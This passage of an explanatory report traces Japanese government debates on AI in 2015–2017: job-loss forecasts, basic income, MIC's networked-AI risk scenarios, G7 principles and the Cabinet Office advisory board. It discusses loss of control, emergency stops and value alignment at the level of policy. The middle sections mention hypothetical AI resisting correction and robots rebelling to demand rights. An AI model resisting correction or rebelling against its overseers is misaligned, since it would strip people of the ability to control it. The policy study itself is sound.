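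The lower figure is not very stable either. A later OECD paper put 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries in the high-risk group and another 32 percent at a risk of 50 to 70 percent, according to IZA World of Labor (2018). Japan had been below average in the earlier study but was among the more exposed countries in the later one.

Arntz and colleagues warned against treating even their own estimate as a forecast of unemployment, because companies adopt technology slowly, workers can move to different tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere. In Japan, the task-based view became common among experts fairly quickly. In the introduction to the National Diet Library's *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence/Robotics and Work/Employment*, Ema wrote that many people now expected AI, at least in the short term, to replace some tasks within expert jobs rather than the jobs themselves.

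### Too few workers

In the United States and Europe, the debate about automation focused largely on inequality. In Japan, officials and companies more often presented AI as an answer to ageing and a shrinking workforce, as Ema also noted. The working-age population had been falling since 1995. A week before NRI's announcement, The Japan Times (2015) reported a government estimate that Japan would have 7.9 million fewer workers by 2030 if the economy did not grow and employment among women and older people did not rise. In eight rural prefectures, including Akita and Kochi, the fall would exceed 20 percent.

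A machine that does a clerk's work is much less of a threat when the employer cannot fill the post than when other clerks are looking for a job. NRI had framed its study from the start as research into how AI might make up for missing workers. In later slides, it presented its famous 49 percent figure as too low, saying that automation could rescue "only" that share of the workforce from the shortage.

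The economy ministry (METI) made its own projections in *新産業構造ビジョン 中間整理* ("Vision for a new industrial structure: interim report"), which a panel under the economist Motoshige Ito published on 27 April 2016. The panel modelled two scenarios. In the "status quo" scenario, companies kept their data to themselves, workers stayed in declining industries, foreign internet platforms took most of the profit, and the number of people in work fell by 7.35 million between 2015 and 2030. In the "transformation" scenario, productivity rose, workers moved to growing fields, and the number in work fell by 1.61 million over the same period.

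A comparison with the expected fall in the labour force suggests that these figures are not estimates of how many jobs AI would destroy. NLI Research Institute (2016) reported the labour force projections in the second column below.

| Scenario | Change in labour force, 2014–2030 | Change in people in work, 2015–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Low growth, little reform | −7.87 million | −7.35 million |
| Higher growth, more reform | −2.25 million | −1.61 million |

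The two sets of scenarios come from different models and do not match exactly, but in both rows the number of available workers falls by more than the number employed. Most of the "lost" jobs were therefore probably ones that no worker would have been available to fill.

The larger change was in the kind of work. The panel expected fewer factory workers, cashiers, bank tellers and accounts staff, and more researchers, IT specialists, carers and waiters in expensive restaurants. The labour ministry's *技術革新が労働に与える影響について* ("The effects of technological innovation on labour") summarises the transformation scenario as a gain of 1.9 million jobs that depend on a human touch and 350,000 technical jobs, and a loss of 3.86 million mostly routine jobs. METI was also arguing for its own programme, since the better scenario was the one in which the country followed METI's advice.

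A labour shortage does not protect workers who lack the training to fill the vacant posts, such as a part-time data clerk when an engineer retires. Yamamoto, an economist at Keio University, told the labour ministry's panel in December 2017 that Japanese employment practices had preserved many routine tasks that companies elsewhere had already automated. This had kept wage gaps relatively small, but the jobs might disappear suddenly once companies did automate. According to the ministry's summary, *第３回労働政策基本部会（12月5日開催）ヒアリング概要*, Yamamoto was most worried about temporary and part-time workers, to whom companies had passed much of the routine work.

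### Inoue's case for a basic income

Tomohiro Inoue, an economist at Komazawa University, thought the labor shortage would be temporary. Inoue expected a general AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work to appear around 2030 and to be in wide use by about 2045. Earlier machines had replaced people at particular tasks, and those people had moved to other work, but a general AI could do that work too. Most income would then go to the owners of the machines and a few remaining workers, and everyone else would be poor. In a 2016 book, *人工知能と経済の未来* ("AI and the future of the economy"), Inoue suggested that only about a tenth of the population might still be working.

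Inoue's solution was a basic income, a regular payment to everyone without a means test or a duty to look for work. Welfare systems that support people between jobs make less sense when there are few jobs to return to. Inoue proposed introducing the payment in stages and choosing its level carefully. The book's example was 70,000 yen a month, which would cost roughly 100 trillion yen a year, about as much as the central government's budget at the time.

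The Kansai Association of Corporate Executives, an employers' group in western Japan, heard Inoue speak but was not persuaded. In its 2017 recommendations, it classed both the singularity and mass job loss as "leaps" beyond the evidence. It argued that Japanese workers would lose their jobs when their employers lost to more automated foreign competitors, so the remedy was to automate faster. It added that a country that fell behind could not fund a basic income, and noted that 76.9 percent of Swiss voters had rejected one in June 2016.

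The cost is a serious objection in the short run. It is weaker in the world Inoue described, because machines that can replace nearly everyone would produce a great deal, and the government could tax their owners. That assumes the owners are subject to Japanese tax. If foreign platforms took most of the profit, as METI feared, Japan could face mass unemployment without being able to tax that profit.

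Other economists preferred training. Iwamoto (2020), in *AIが日本の雇用に与える影響の将来予測と政策提言* ("Forecasts of AI's effects on Japanese employment and policy proposals"), distinguished redistribution, which deals with inequality after it appears, from training and employment policy, which tries to prevent it. The choice depends largely on whether the general AI Inoue expected is developed, because it would leave little other work for people to train for.

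### What workers told the surveys

Despite alarming headlines, just over half of Japanese workers surveyed for a 2016 government white paper did not plan to prepare for AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked 1,106 workers in Japan and 1,105 in the United States how they would respond as AI spread, and let them choose more than one answer. *Overview of 2016 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2016) reports that 51.2 percent of the Japanese chose "I will not make any particular response or preparations", compared with 22.8 percent of the Americans. It also reports that 28 percent of the Japanese planned to learn AI skills to continue in their current work, compared with 46.7 percent of the Americans.

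MIC read the answers about preparation as a lack of initiative. Another possible reason is that many Japanese employees expect their employer to train them and move them to a new post, so they have less need to plan for themselves. Because the question was about preparation, the answers do not measure how much people feared AI.

The economist Masayuki Morikawa asked about 10,000 people in Japan which work they would want humans to keep doing. According to the labour ministry's summary, 58.9 percent chose services that depend on communication, such as childcare, medicine and teaching, while 21.8 percent chose work such as driving. These preferences matter to the forecasts because a service will keep its staff if customers refuse to accept it from a machine, even when a machine could provide it.

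### The forecasts in 2026

AI has advanced much further than the sceptics expected. In 2025 the Japanese company LifePrompt gave that year's University of Tokyo entrance exam to OpenAI's o1 model, which scored above the pass mark for the stream that leads to medicine, the hardest to enter. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It is still debatable whether they understand meaning in Arai's sense, but they have passed the limit that Arai predicted a lack of understanding would place on their abilities. Matsuo's doubt about AI creating AI also looks weaker, since AI writes much of the code companies use to develop new models, although people still direct the work.

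Yamakawa and Inoue, who expected general AI around 2030, were closer on timing. But progress came mainly from training very large networks on text and other data, and hardly at all from copying the brain's layout.

NRI's experts correctly predicted that office work would be exposed to automation, but they were wrong about creative work. Their list of the 100 safest occupations included copywriters, graphic designers, composers and freelance writers, and generative AI now produces passable versions of their work. Taxi drivers were on the list of the most replaceable occupations, though nearly all Japanese taxis still have human drivers.

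Employment has risen, not fallen as projected. According to the government's Labour Force Survey, it grew from about 64 million people in 2015 to almost 68 million in 2024, because far more women and older people took jobs than even the optimistic scenario had assumed. Unemployment was about 2.5 percent in 2025. METI's projections run to 2030, but for employment to fall even 1.61 million below its 2015 level, Japan would now have to lose more than 5 million jobs in a few years.

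Japan ended a decade of rapidly improving AI with more people in work. This shows how little a technical estimate reveals about employment, but it does not refute NRI, which estimated what computers could do rather than what employers would choose, and whose period of 10 to 20 years began only in 2025.

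## MIC's 2015 and 2016 reports on networked AI

During public debate over whether the singularity was coming, MIC asked its study group on the future of information technology to consider the question, and the group gave its answer in June 2015. MIC's next council, the AI Networking Review Conference, spent the first half of 2016 on more immediate problems: how AI systems would connect to each other, what might go wrong and what developers should do about it.

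### The study group's answer to Kurzweil

The study group divided Kurzweil's prediction, in which AI reproduces itself and improves at an accelerating rate, into three questions:

1. Can people build an AI that completely surpasses human intelligence?
2. If so, when?
3. Could that AI reproduce itself?

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications restated the group's conclusion in a footnote to its full report of June 2016. Most members expected AI to surpass people in some respects by 2045, but not to match a human being who has a body and lives among others. Over a longer period, however, they thought AI could surpass people.

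The condition about bodies and social life sets a high standard. A program could read scans better than any doctor and still fall short, because it cannot examine a patient by touch or earn a family's trust over the years. But it also makes the judgment less useful for thinking about safety, since an AI could do great damage without a body or a social life.

The restated conclusion contains no answer to the question about self-reproduction. This is a serious gap because an AI that surpassed people but could not produce better AI would change the world without setting off runaway progress.

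According to the interim report that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in April 2016, the group was certain that machines would soon have advanced powers of recognition, judgment and even creation, possibly equal to people's. It wanted the government to design laws and policies on that assumption, whether or not the singularity occurred. It also listed five urgent tasks: principles for research and development, legal and ethical problems, privacy, the design of a society that includes AI, and a study of AI's effects and risks.

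### AI networking and its four stages

The Review Conference began considering this list in February 2016. It held five full meetings and thirteen smaller ones, mostly of its subcommittees on the economy, on society and people, and on law and risk.

The members soon narrowed the subject from "intelligent ICT" to AI networking, by which they meant building communication networks that contain AI and then improving them, for example by linking one AI to another. They treated nearly all AI as part of such a network, because almost any AI can be connected to one. They distinguished AI networking from the "internet of things", which connects objects, because an AI network could also connect people through virtual reality or a brain-machine link. One recorded opinion was that a network of AIs might be more efficient than a single "monster AI".

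The conference adapted four stages of development from the study group:

1. AI alone. Each AI helps people without cooperating with other AIs, though it may use the internet. Examples include searching past court cases for a law firm or checking insurance claims.
2. AIs together. AIs exchange what they have learned and coordinate automatically. A self-driving car, for instance, could pass on the state of the road to the cars behind it through sensors on roadside poles. Some AIs would manage groups of specialised ones.
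3. Extended people. Sensors and robotic devices improve people's senses and strength, and computers read information from the brain and feed it back.
4. Coexistence. AI networks surround people like air and are indispensable to almost everyone. They might serve as a capable butler, or share people's joys and troubles like a friend or relative.

These stages measure how closely AI is connected to other AI and to people, so even a highly intelligent AI working alone would belong to the earliest stage. The conference used the stages to predict when each risk would appear, so basing them on connection affected much of its later work.

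The members also forecast that sensors and robots would help with housework by about 2018, adapting to each person's routine, and that AI would hold natural conversations by about 2030. The housework date was much too early, and the conversation date was several years too late.

The conference relied on the Mitsubishi Research Institute for the economic effects. The institute interviewed at least five experts on each industry and estimated that AI networking would add 121 trillion yen to Japan's annual output by 2045, compared with a baseline of modest growth. The estimate ranged from 44 trillion to 188 trillion yen, depending on which experts' answers the institute used. It excluded indirect effects, such as new industries, because they were too hard to calculate.

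### The Wisdom Network Society

The conference wanted to build what it called the Wisdom Network Society, or WINS. Earlier Japanese laws and plans had aimed at a society built on information and knowledge. The members defined intelligence as the ability to analyse data, information and knowledge and create more of them, and wisdom as the human ability to use intelligence to deal with a situation. Under these definitions, AI can supply intelligence but only people can have wisdom. In WINS, people would use AI networks to connect their wisdom and so cooperate across distances in every field. The conference considered this compatible with Society 5.0, the cabinet's vision from the same winter.

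In its June report, the conference described the coexistence stage as one in which "people and AI networks" coexist, but WINS as a society in which people coexist with AI networks. It explained that it chose the second wording to make people the subject of the sentence and the centre of society.

WINS had eight basic ideas:

1. Everyone shares in the benefits of AI networks.
2. People use AI networks safely, as autonomous individuals with human dignity.
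3. Innovative research and fair competition produce varied and advanced AI networks.
4. Technology and institutions keep AI networks controllable and transparent.
5. Many different groups take part democratically in decisions about AI networks.
6. AI networks join physical and digital space harmoniously.
7. Cooperation within and between regions makes local communities livelier.
8. People around the world use their connected wisdom to solve global problems.

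Most of these are hopes that few people would dispute. Controllability and transparency are more demanding, because a particular system either has them or lacks them. By mentioning institutions as well as technology, the conference also recognised that being able to shut a system down is of little use if nobody has the authority to do it.

The members saw that the most complete version of WINS might conflict with its own ideas. They noted that if AI networks joined people seamlessly, people's ideas of happiness might become more and more alike, which would not suit a society in which individuals pursue happiness in their own way. One participant said that an abnormally happy society would look as if someone were controlling it. The conference did not resolve this, but held that dignity and autonomy should remain fixed values, however much people changed.

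The report also responded only briefly to the fear that AI would come to rule people, stating that people still design AI and write the rules of the game. This was true in 2016, but people can write a game's rules and still lose to an AI that plays it better, as happened when AlphaGo beat the go professional Lee Sedol that March.

### Loss of control among ten risks

The interim report of April 2016 lists ten types of risk. Four concern AI networks that fail to work properly: poor security, faults in the communication network, opacity and loss of control. The other six concern harm to people's rights or to the legal order: accidents, crime, harm to consumers, loss of privacy, damage to human dignity and autonomy, and damage to democracy and government.

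The conference then estimated when each risk would appear. It expected hacking, accidents, crime, opacity and privacy violations while AIs still worked alone. Once AIs worked together, their interactions might have unintended effects. Manipulation of people's consciousness would become a concern when machines could read and influence the brain. Last, in the coexistence stage, the conference expected threats to democracy and loss of control, since a highly autonomous AI network might run wild.

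It also separated risks whose probability and harm experts could predict, such as drone accidents, from uncertain ones, such as humanity losing control of AI networks.

The timing is the weakest part of this scheme. Whether people can control an AI depends largely on how capable and autonomous it is, but the four stages do not measure either. The conference called the timing provisional and wanted preparations for surprises.

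The members looked to food safety for a way to handle risk. In that field, Japanese officials assess a risk, decide how to manage it and discuss it with the people affected. The members also considered the precautionary principle, which calls for preventive action against serious or irreversible harm even without scientific proof. They noted that experts disagree about what the principle means and that preventing one risk can create another. They left open how far to apply it to AI.

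The conference's members thought that rules alone would not be enough, because officials cannot easily predict when an uncertain risk will appear. They recommended adding economic incentives, public information and self-regulation. This is reasonable for harms that society can correct afterwards, but the same uncertainty could equally justify stricter rules in advance to prevent an irreversible loss of control. The conference instead proposed imagining several possible futures and preparing for each.

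### Twenty scenarios about robots

The conference tried this out on robots in chapter 4 of its June report. Robots are physical objects, so it is relatively easy to picture how people will use them and what could go wrong. Four members did much of the work on the scenarios.

The table below follows the official summary by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. "Joint tests" are checks on how connected systems behave together.

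| What happens | Stage | Likelihood | Harm | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers take over a robot and use it to leak data or attack other systems | AI alone | High | Medium | Keep logs; find and fix weaknesses |
| Hackers attack the cloud or AI network behind the robots | AIs together | High | Large | The same, with new joint tests if needed |
| A network delay or failure stops a robot or makes it act unexpectedly | AI alone | High | Medium | Find the cause; repeat joint tests if needed |
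| Unplanned connections between components make a robot act unexpectedly | AIs together | Low | Large | Find the cause; repeat joint tests if needed |
| A poor interface hides why a robot acted as it did | AI alone | High | Small | Keep logs |
| Several AIs operate one robot, and nobody can trace its reasons | AIs together | Medium | Large | Keep logs; find the cause; repeat joint tests if needed |
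| Someone hijacks a robot's built-in software or sends it a false update, and people lose control of it | AI alone | Low | Large | Disconnect the robot, stop or restart it, then repair it |
| A level 3 (partly self-driving) car fails, and a driver who is out of practice cannot take over | AI alone (2020s) | Medium | Medium | Tests and courses for drivers; monitoring |
| The driver of a level 3 car lets go of the wheel and cannot react in an emergency | AI alone | Medium | Medium | Tests and courses for drivers; monitoring |
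| Self-driving cars share false information, paralyse traffic and cause accidents | AIs together | Low | Large | Prepare to run the system by hand |
| Criminals use a friendly-looking humanoid robot to collect money from fraud victims | AI alone | Medium | Medium | Register robots and make them display an ID |
| A criminal takes over an AI linked to someone's brain and commits a crime through that person | Extended people | Uncertain | Medium | Better security; logs; decide who is responsible |
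| An owner does not update a robot dog, and a virus lets burglars use it | AI alone | High | Medium | Automatic updates; stop and disconnect infected robots |
| The company behind a robot dog's singing goes bankrupt, the dog falls silent, and the shock harms its elderly owner's health | AIs together | Medium | Medium | Let owners move their data to another service |
| A service robot spreads wrong or discriminatory conclusions about someone's health | AI alone | Uncertain | Uncertain | Monitor automatic profiling or provide a way to correct it |
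| A robot overhears a conversation, and a drone delivers unwanted goods that the user cannot stop | AIs together | Medium | Medium | A complaints desk; limits on access to the home |
| A robot manipulates the information a user receives, and so the user's decisions | AIs together | Medium | Large | Set indicators at the design stage |
| Someone builds a robot copy of a dead person from genetic and other data | Extended people | Low | Uncertain (a value judgment) | Debate in advance whether to ban such robots or allow them and regulate later |
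| Foreigners, possibly including terrorists, "enter" Japan through remote-controlled robots without passing immigration | AI alone | Low | Uncertain | Log access; restrict it in emergencies |
| Abandoned "stray robots" band together and demand rights such as the vote | Coexistence | Low | Large | Consider registering robots; restrict the development of AI that might rebel |

Only the attack on the cloud scored high for likelihood and large for harm. One break-in there could affect every robot that depends on the same system, which shows why the conference cared about networks.

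The responses are mostly modest. Many involve keeping records, finding the cause and testing again, which help after something has gone wrong. To prevent an uprising of stray robots, however, the conference suggested restricting in advance the development of AI that might rebel against people, which is probably the most far-reaching measure in the table. It also wanted experts to assess whether robots could become intelligent enough to demand rights, and whether they would do so.

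The members concluded that people could lose control of AI much earlier than the interim report had predicted, at least locally and on a small scale, as with the hijacked robot or the driver who cannot take over. They also found that failures could spread from one AI or robot to others, so society had to prepare for chains of failures across a network.

### What the scenarios can and cannot show

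A scenario can show that a kind of harm is possible and who would have to act. For example, when the robot dog stops singing because a company has closed, its owner suffers even though nobody has attacked the dog and no part has broken. An engineer looking only for defects would probably miss this harm. The proposed remedy, letting owners move their data to another service, follows directly from the scenario.

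The method cannot show how likely the harm is, because the conference did not collect accident records or test any robots. The ratings of low, medium and high are not defined numerically, so readers cannot tell whether a "medium" risk means one accident in a hundred or one in a million. The conference presented the scenarios only as a first trial and wanted others to add to them and keep revising them.

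The choice of robots also affected the results. The members chose them in June partly because the risks of robots were easy to picture, though they had noted in April that non-experts tend to overestimate such risks. The choice was sensible for a first attempt, but it left out AI without a body, such as programs that screen job applicants or trade shares. A participant also warned that listing some risks might delay the response to unlisted ones.

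Between April and June, the expected arrival of loss of control seemed to move earlier, partly because the conference broadened the term. In April, it meant a highly autonomous AI network running wild. In June, it also covered a hijacked robot and a car whose driver is out of practice. The members were right that these smaller failures needed attention soon, but none of the twenty scenarios involved a capable AI that resists correction while pursuing a goal people gave it. The closest was the scenario about stray robots, which is easy to dismiss because the robots demand the vote.

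### Eight principles for Takamatsu

In the April report's proposals for developers, the conference took this deeper problem more seriously. Under controllability, it wanted developers to assess the risk that an AI might modify itself and then behave in ways nobody intended. It listed ways to limit what an AI can do, such as restricting its network access and building in an emergency stop. It also listed ways to influence what an AI tries to do, such as setting its goals and reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training.

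For both approaches, it cited *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines how people might control an AI far more intelligent than themselves. Research on long-term risk was therefore part of the Japanese work on principles from the first draft, but the conference listed these methods for further study and did not require developers to use them. In June it added the question of how to control an AI that has lost its connection to the system controlling it.

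Little of this detail reached other governments. As MIC's minister, Takaichi gave the other G7 ministers a single page, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* by MIC (総務省), with one sentence for each principle:

1. Transparency: ensure that people can explain and verify how an AI network system behaves.
2. User assistance: take care that the system helps users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose.
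3. Controllability: ensure that humans can control the system.
4. Security: ensure that the system is robust and dependable.
5. Safety: take care that the system does not endanger the life or body of users or third parties.
6. Privacy: take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
7. Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development.
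8. Accountability: researchers and developers answer to users and others with a stake in the system.

Takaichi proposed that the G7 countries lead an international discussion of such principles with help from the OECD, and the other countries agreed.

The principles differ in strength. The English text uses "ensuring" for transparency, controllability and security, but only "giving consideration" for user assistance, safety and privacy. Taken literally, this wording would require developers to guarantee that people could control an AI, but only to take care that it did not injure anyone. The weaker wording on safety may reflect the fact that nobody can promise a machine will never hurt someone, although in 2016 nobody could promise that people would always be able to control an AI that modified itself, either.

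## The Cabinet Office advisory board's report of 2017

While MIC's experts were drafting principles for developers, the Cabinet Office asked a smaller group how AI would affect society. The Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society met six times between 30 May 2016 and 20 January 2017, under the minister for science and technology policy. Its report, *「人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会」報告書*, is dated 24 March 2017. The board set out to identify questions for others to answer and wrote no principles of its own.

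Yuko Harayama chaired the board. The Cabinet Office's list of members includes three lawyers (Shinya Ouchi, Fumio Shimpo and Izumi Hayashi), two economists (Noriyuki Yanagawa and Masazumi Wakatabe) and Shoko Suzuki, a philosopher of education. Kazuo Hashimoto of Waseda University had been building AI systems since the boom of the 1980s, and Toru Nishikawa ran Preferred Networks, a deep-learning company. The other three, Noriko Arai, Yutaka Matsuo and Arisa Ema, were already prominent in the Japanese debate. Officials from MIC and seven other ministries and government offices attended as observers.

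The members decided to use the term "AI technology" instead of "AI". An expert from Preferred Networks had warned that "AI" would make readers think a real artificial intelligence already existed. Arai agreed, and wanted the report to explain that nobody had yet built one and that "AI technology" meant what researchers had produced while trying to do so.

### From cases to common issues

Matsuo thought discussions of AI and ethics easily became vague, because anyone can comment on the subject. The board tried to prevent this by starting from particular uses of AI. At the fifth meeting, in October 2016, officials described the procedure, which had five steps:

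1. The board chose four fields: mobility, manufacturing, personal services, and conversation. They were familiar to the public or matched the strengths of Japanese industry.
2. For each field, the members described how people might use AI in the near future and what problems could follow.
3. They sorted the problems into six kinds of issue. Three came from ELSI (ethical, legal and social), and the board added economic, educational and research issues.
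4. Officials picked the most typical cases and set them side by side in a large table, with a column for each field and a section for each kind of issue.
5. They marked similar problems in the same colour, read across the columns and wrote down what the cases had in common.

One member gave the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that mistakes the bag of a newly launched snack for a child and brakes hard, so that the car behind runs into it. Self-driving cars raise the ethical question of whom to protect when the car must endanger either the driver or a pedestrian, and the legal question of who pays for an accident. Harayama named the car company, the AI developer and the supplier of the data as candidates. But negligence law depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen that the car would mistake the bag for a child.

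The Cabinet Office's extracts from the discussions include examples of the same problem in other fields. A robot had killed a 22-year-old contract worker at a Volkswagen factory. A robotic suit that reads electrical signals from its wearer's muscles might injure a bystander, and a court would have to decide whether the signal counted as an intention. A program might write a web page that defames someone. The officials saw a common need in such cases for the law to make clear who is responsible and for insurance to cover harm that nobody can predict.

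Arai did not think insurance could do so much. Self-driving cars might save many lives overall and still kill a few people in strange ways, and unlike patients who accept a new treatment, those people would not have agreed to the risk. Two makers' cars might also behave differently in the same situation because they had learned from different data, so it was unclear who should buy the insurance. Ouchi added that the draft did not distinguish private from compulsory insurance, or civil from criminal liability, and that specialists would find many flaws in it. The board kept insurance in the heading of its final recommendation. The fields in the table did share a problem, but the table showed this only by leaving out details needed to solve it.

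The same recommendation covers the risk of not using AI. One member compared this to blood transfusion, where HIV testing is now standard. If AI became equally routine, a hospital or company might be at fault for not using it.

Hashimoto pointed out in October that the table had no section on research, and an official conceded that the board had not discussed what researchers do. The draft text on research instead followed MIC's eight principles of April 2016. The board therefore seems to have taken its call for controllable AI largely from MIC rather than from its own cases.

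### What the board found

The table below combines the headings of the final report with the officials' explanation of the draft in January 2017.

| Kind of issue | Main points |
|---|---|
| Ethical | The balance between human and AI judgment will shift, and people's ethics may change with it. AI may steer people's feelings, beliefs and behaviour, or rank them, without their knowledge. New abilities may change how people see humanity. People will differ over the value of things AI makes. |
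| Legal | Clarify liability and provide insurance. Protect privacy while making use of big data. Consider contracts and guidelines, as well as exclusive rights, for works made with AI. Be ready to rethink basic concepts such as individual responsibility. |
| Economic | Workers' tasks will change. Companies will need to make decisions faster and change how people work. The government should help people move between jobs. |
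| Educational | Teach people what AI does well and badly. Develop the abilities that only humans have. |
| Social | Respect people's freedom to use AI or not. Deal with unequal access, unfairly shared costs and discrimination. Watch for dependence on AI, extreme rejection of it, and conflict between those who want it and those who do not. |
| Research | Researchers should act ethically and make AI secure, controllable and transparent. Inform the public accurately. Involve the humanities and social sciences. Support many kinds of AI, not only machine learning. |

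The concern about hidden manipulation extended to chatbots. The members discussed a man, featured in a television documentary, who had fallen in love with Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot. They asked how far companies should be allowed to sell romance with an AI, and whether an AI should always identify itself as one. Matsuo and Hashimoto replied that advertisers already influence people in similar ways. They do, but unlike most advertisements, a chatbot can converse with one person and adapt to their replies for months. Disclosure would not fully solve the problem, since someone can love a chatbot while knowing it is a program. The case fits better under the board's social heading, because dependence can be harmful even when nothing is hidden.

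The freedom not to use AI is hard to protect when people cannot tell whether AI is being used. Harayama wanted people who had accepted AI to be able to change their minds and have their data deleted. Ema expected that some people would always want to deal with a human. But Arai noted that companies mostly sell AI to other companies, which build it into their own services. A patient who receives a diagnosis cannot tell whether AI contributed to it, and so cannot refuse its use. Arai concluded that providers would first have to disclose their use of AI, and that the public would then need enough knowledge to judge it.

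On education, the board followed Arai closely. It wanted schools to make human abilities as different as possible from those of AI, and officials gave imagination, communication for joint work and a deep understanding of meaning as examples. They argued that schools should start early because education takes a long time. That length of time is also a problem for the advice, because a curriculum built around the weaknesses of current AI may be out of date before the first pupils finish it. A child who entered primary school in April 2017 will leave high school in March 2029, and AI has already become much better at working with language than it was when the board met.

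The board did not expect AI to end work, but it warned that Japan could have unemployment and a labour shortage at the same time if people could not move into the new jobs. Ouchi, a labour lawyer, found companies too relaxed about this and urged the government to plan for a fairly pessimistic scenario. Ouchi also wanted employment and education policy to work together. The final report names both in the same recommendation and places its education chapter directly after its economy chapter.

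Wakatabe wanted clear policy proposals too. Harayama thought it would be difficult at that stage to make specific proposals to individual ministries, and preferred to tell them what to consider. Shimpo wanted the board to present its work as only a beginning, so that critics would not mistake it for the full extent of the government's thinking.

### What the public said

The board consulted the public in three ways. The first, an online questionnaire, ran from 7 to 31 July 2016 and drew 110 relevant responses. The Cabinet Office cautioned in its summary that respondents chose to take part and that their views do not represent the whole population. Many wrote about practical needs. One wanted robots to help people with dementia take their medicine at night, saying that home care collapses when the family cannot sleep. Another suggested setting up a body in advance to investigate accidents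 caused by AI.

Some responses looked well beyond the near future. One person predicted that AI would decide to exterminate humanity to clean up the planet. Another proposed guidelines for building superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) so that humans could correct it immediately if it turned out badly. A third blamed journalists for persuading the public that machines would develop an ego and fight humanity. The officials grouped the first two with comments on crime and war under "misuse and runaway AI".

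The second was a three-hour brainstorming session on 13 October 2016. According to the Cabinet Office's record, five board members, eight students and two outside experts worked in small groups and voted on each other's ideas. They suggested a special zone without AI. One participant thought ethics would change faster than anyone could debate it. Officials told the board that most of the points were familiar.

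The third and largest exercise took place at Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo. According to Cabinet Office (2017), 226 visitors took part in 50 sessions between 16 November 2016 and 26 February 2017, and gave 391 opinions. In each session of about 15 minutes, a museum guide explained one of four topics: self-driving cars, novels written by AI, medical AI or conversation with AI. Visitors then received a drawing of life ten years later and added people and speech to it.

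By January, the museum had counted roughly equal numbers of hopes and worries. The experts had missed some of the worries. One visitor thought it would be sad to come home to the countryside and be met by a self-driving car instead of a parent. Another feared that if AI wrote a different novel for each reader, people would have fewer shared stories to talk about.

Museum staff reported that visitors' opinions largely matched the board's. This is weak support for the board's conclusions, because the museum had modelled its topics on the board's four fields and given visitors a future that researchers considered plausible. People raised extinction and superintelligence in the questionnaire, which was more open. Its 110 responses cannot show how common those fears were, but some respondents wanted the government to look further ahead than the board did.

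### Keeping to the near future

The board's terms of reference limited it to technology that already existed or would exist in the near future. In the November 2016 slides on human-centred policy, Harayama summed this up as "not science fiction!" but also raised "off switches", under the limits of automated decision-making. Off switches for a factory robot or a trading program fit within the board's limit, but the question of whether people can always switch off a machine also leads directly to the long-term problem the board had excluded.

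The members never agreed on how many years the near future covered. Ema complained that the draft moved between immediate and distant effects without distinguishing them. Yanagawa observed that some members expected a given problem in two years and others in ten. At the last meeting, an official in charge of self-driving policy described the same confusion elsewhere, with some people talking about products two or three years away and others about "dreams" for 2030.

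Fear of AI was one reason for the limit. Wakatabe said in October that films strongly influenced how people thought about AI, and that many worried about something like Skynet, the computer system that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. Wakatabe thought the report could calm them by making clear that it dealt only with realistic technology. Harayama did not want to seem to ignore such ideas, and proposed a separate box explaining why experts did not consider them worth discussing.

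The box became a two-page column titled "Will artificial intelligence surpass humans?" Officials summarised the draft at the January meeting. After collecting experts' opinions, they had concluded that superintelligence was very unlikely to come from extending existing methods such as machine learning, and that there was no prospect of it for several decades. But their ending was more open than Harayama had suggested in October. They said that realistic discussion based on an accurate view of the technology and discussion that always considers the worst case, however unlikely, could both be valid, and that people should think about how to connect them. The board would take up the realistic discussion and leave the worst-case discussion to other organisations.

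### Two challenges at the last meeting

Yanagawa did not object to the limit but wanted the board to be honest about it. Yanagawa said that legal issues would obviously also arise if AI threatened to destroy humanity, and that readers should not think the board's list was complete. Harayama agreed to make the limits clearer.

Hashimoto's challenge was more fundamental because it concerned technology that engineers could already imagine building. Hashimoto worried about a program that takes in data and returns a judgment only if it was put into an autonomous system that makes decisions, learns from the results, shares its experience with other systems and draws on knowledge from the internet. Such a system might learn faster than its designers had imagined, and people might no longer be able to trace why it acted as it did.

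Harayama replied that the report was about balancing human and AI judgment, with AI as one input, and that the draft already covered Hashimoto's point. Arai said the board could ask a company to be transparent about the AI in its own product, but not to answer for everything that might happen once the product connected to other systems, which was a matter for separate research.

Arai was right that a company cannot reasonably guarantee the behaviour of systems it does not control. But this is also why the problem needed a government body's attention. If no single company can answer for a network of systems, companies acting separately will not make it safe. MIC had taken a similar view of networks the year before, warning that failures could spread from one AI to another.

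Matsuo had just returned from a conference at Asilomar, California, where leading AI researchers had discussed how to teach machines human values. Matsuo told the board that those discussions were very close to its own, but the examples suggest a difference. Researchers at Asilomar saw value alignment, or making an AI's goals match those of people, as a technical problem. A psychologist answered that people often do not act on the values they profess, so a machine could not learn those values from their behaviour. One of the board's own members, by contrast, had told it that the main problem was choosing the right purpose for AI, and that AI would not run out of control once people had chosen it.

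The board also left out the military use of AI. Ema had raised it at the start and again in October, arguing that not discussing it was the worst choice. Harayama called the subject delicate and admitted at the end that the board had failed to include it. The omission cannot have been because the technology was too distant, since the board's limit allowed for any technology already in use. Matsuo recommended that the government consider AI ethics from a cybersecurity perspective, since experts in that field assume from the start that somebody has bad intentions.

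### Was the limit justified?

The board had good reasons to rule out superintelligence. Twelve people with six meetings could not cover everything, and most of them were not AI researchers. They knew a lot about contracts, employment and schools, and cases from those areas gave ministries something they could act on. Speculation about superintelligence might well have dominated the discussion and produced little that an official could use. Calming the public was a much weaker reason, because it assumed that the fear was mistaken, and the board could not easily establish that after ruling out the subject.

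The case against the limit does not depend on superintelligence being likely, because some work has to start long before anyone needs the result. The board wanted to change schools early because children take years to educate, but it did not apply the same reasoning to research on how to control advanced AI, which may take just as long.

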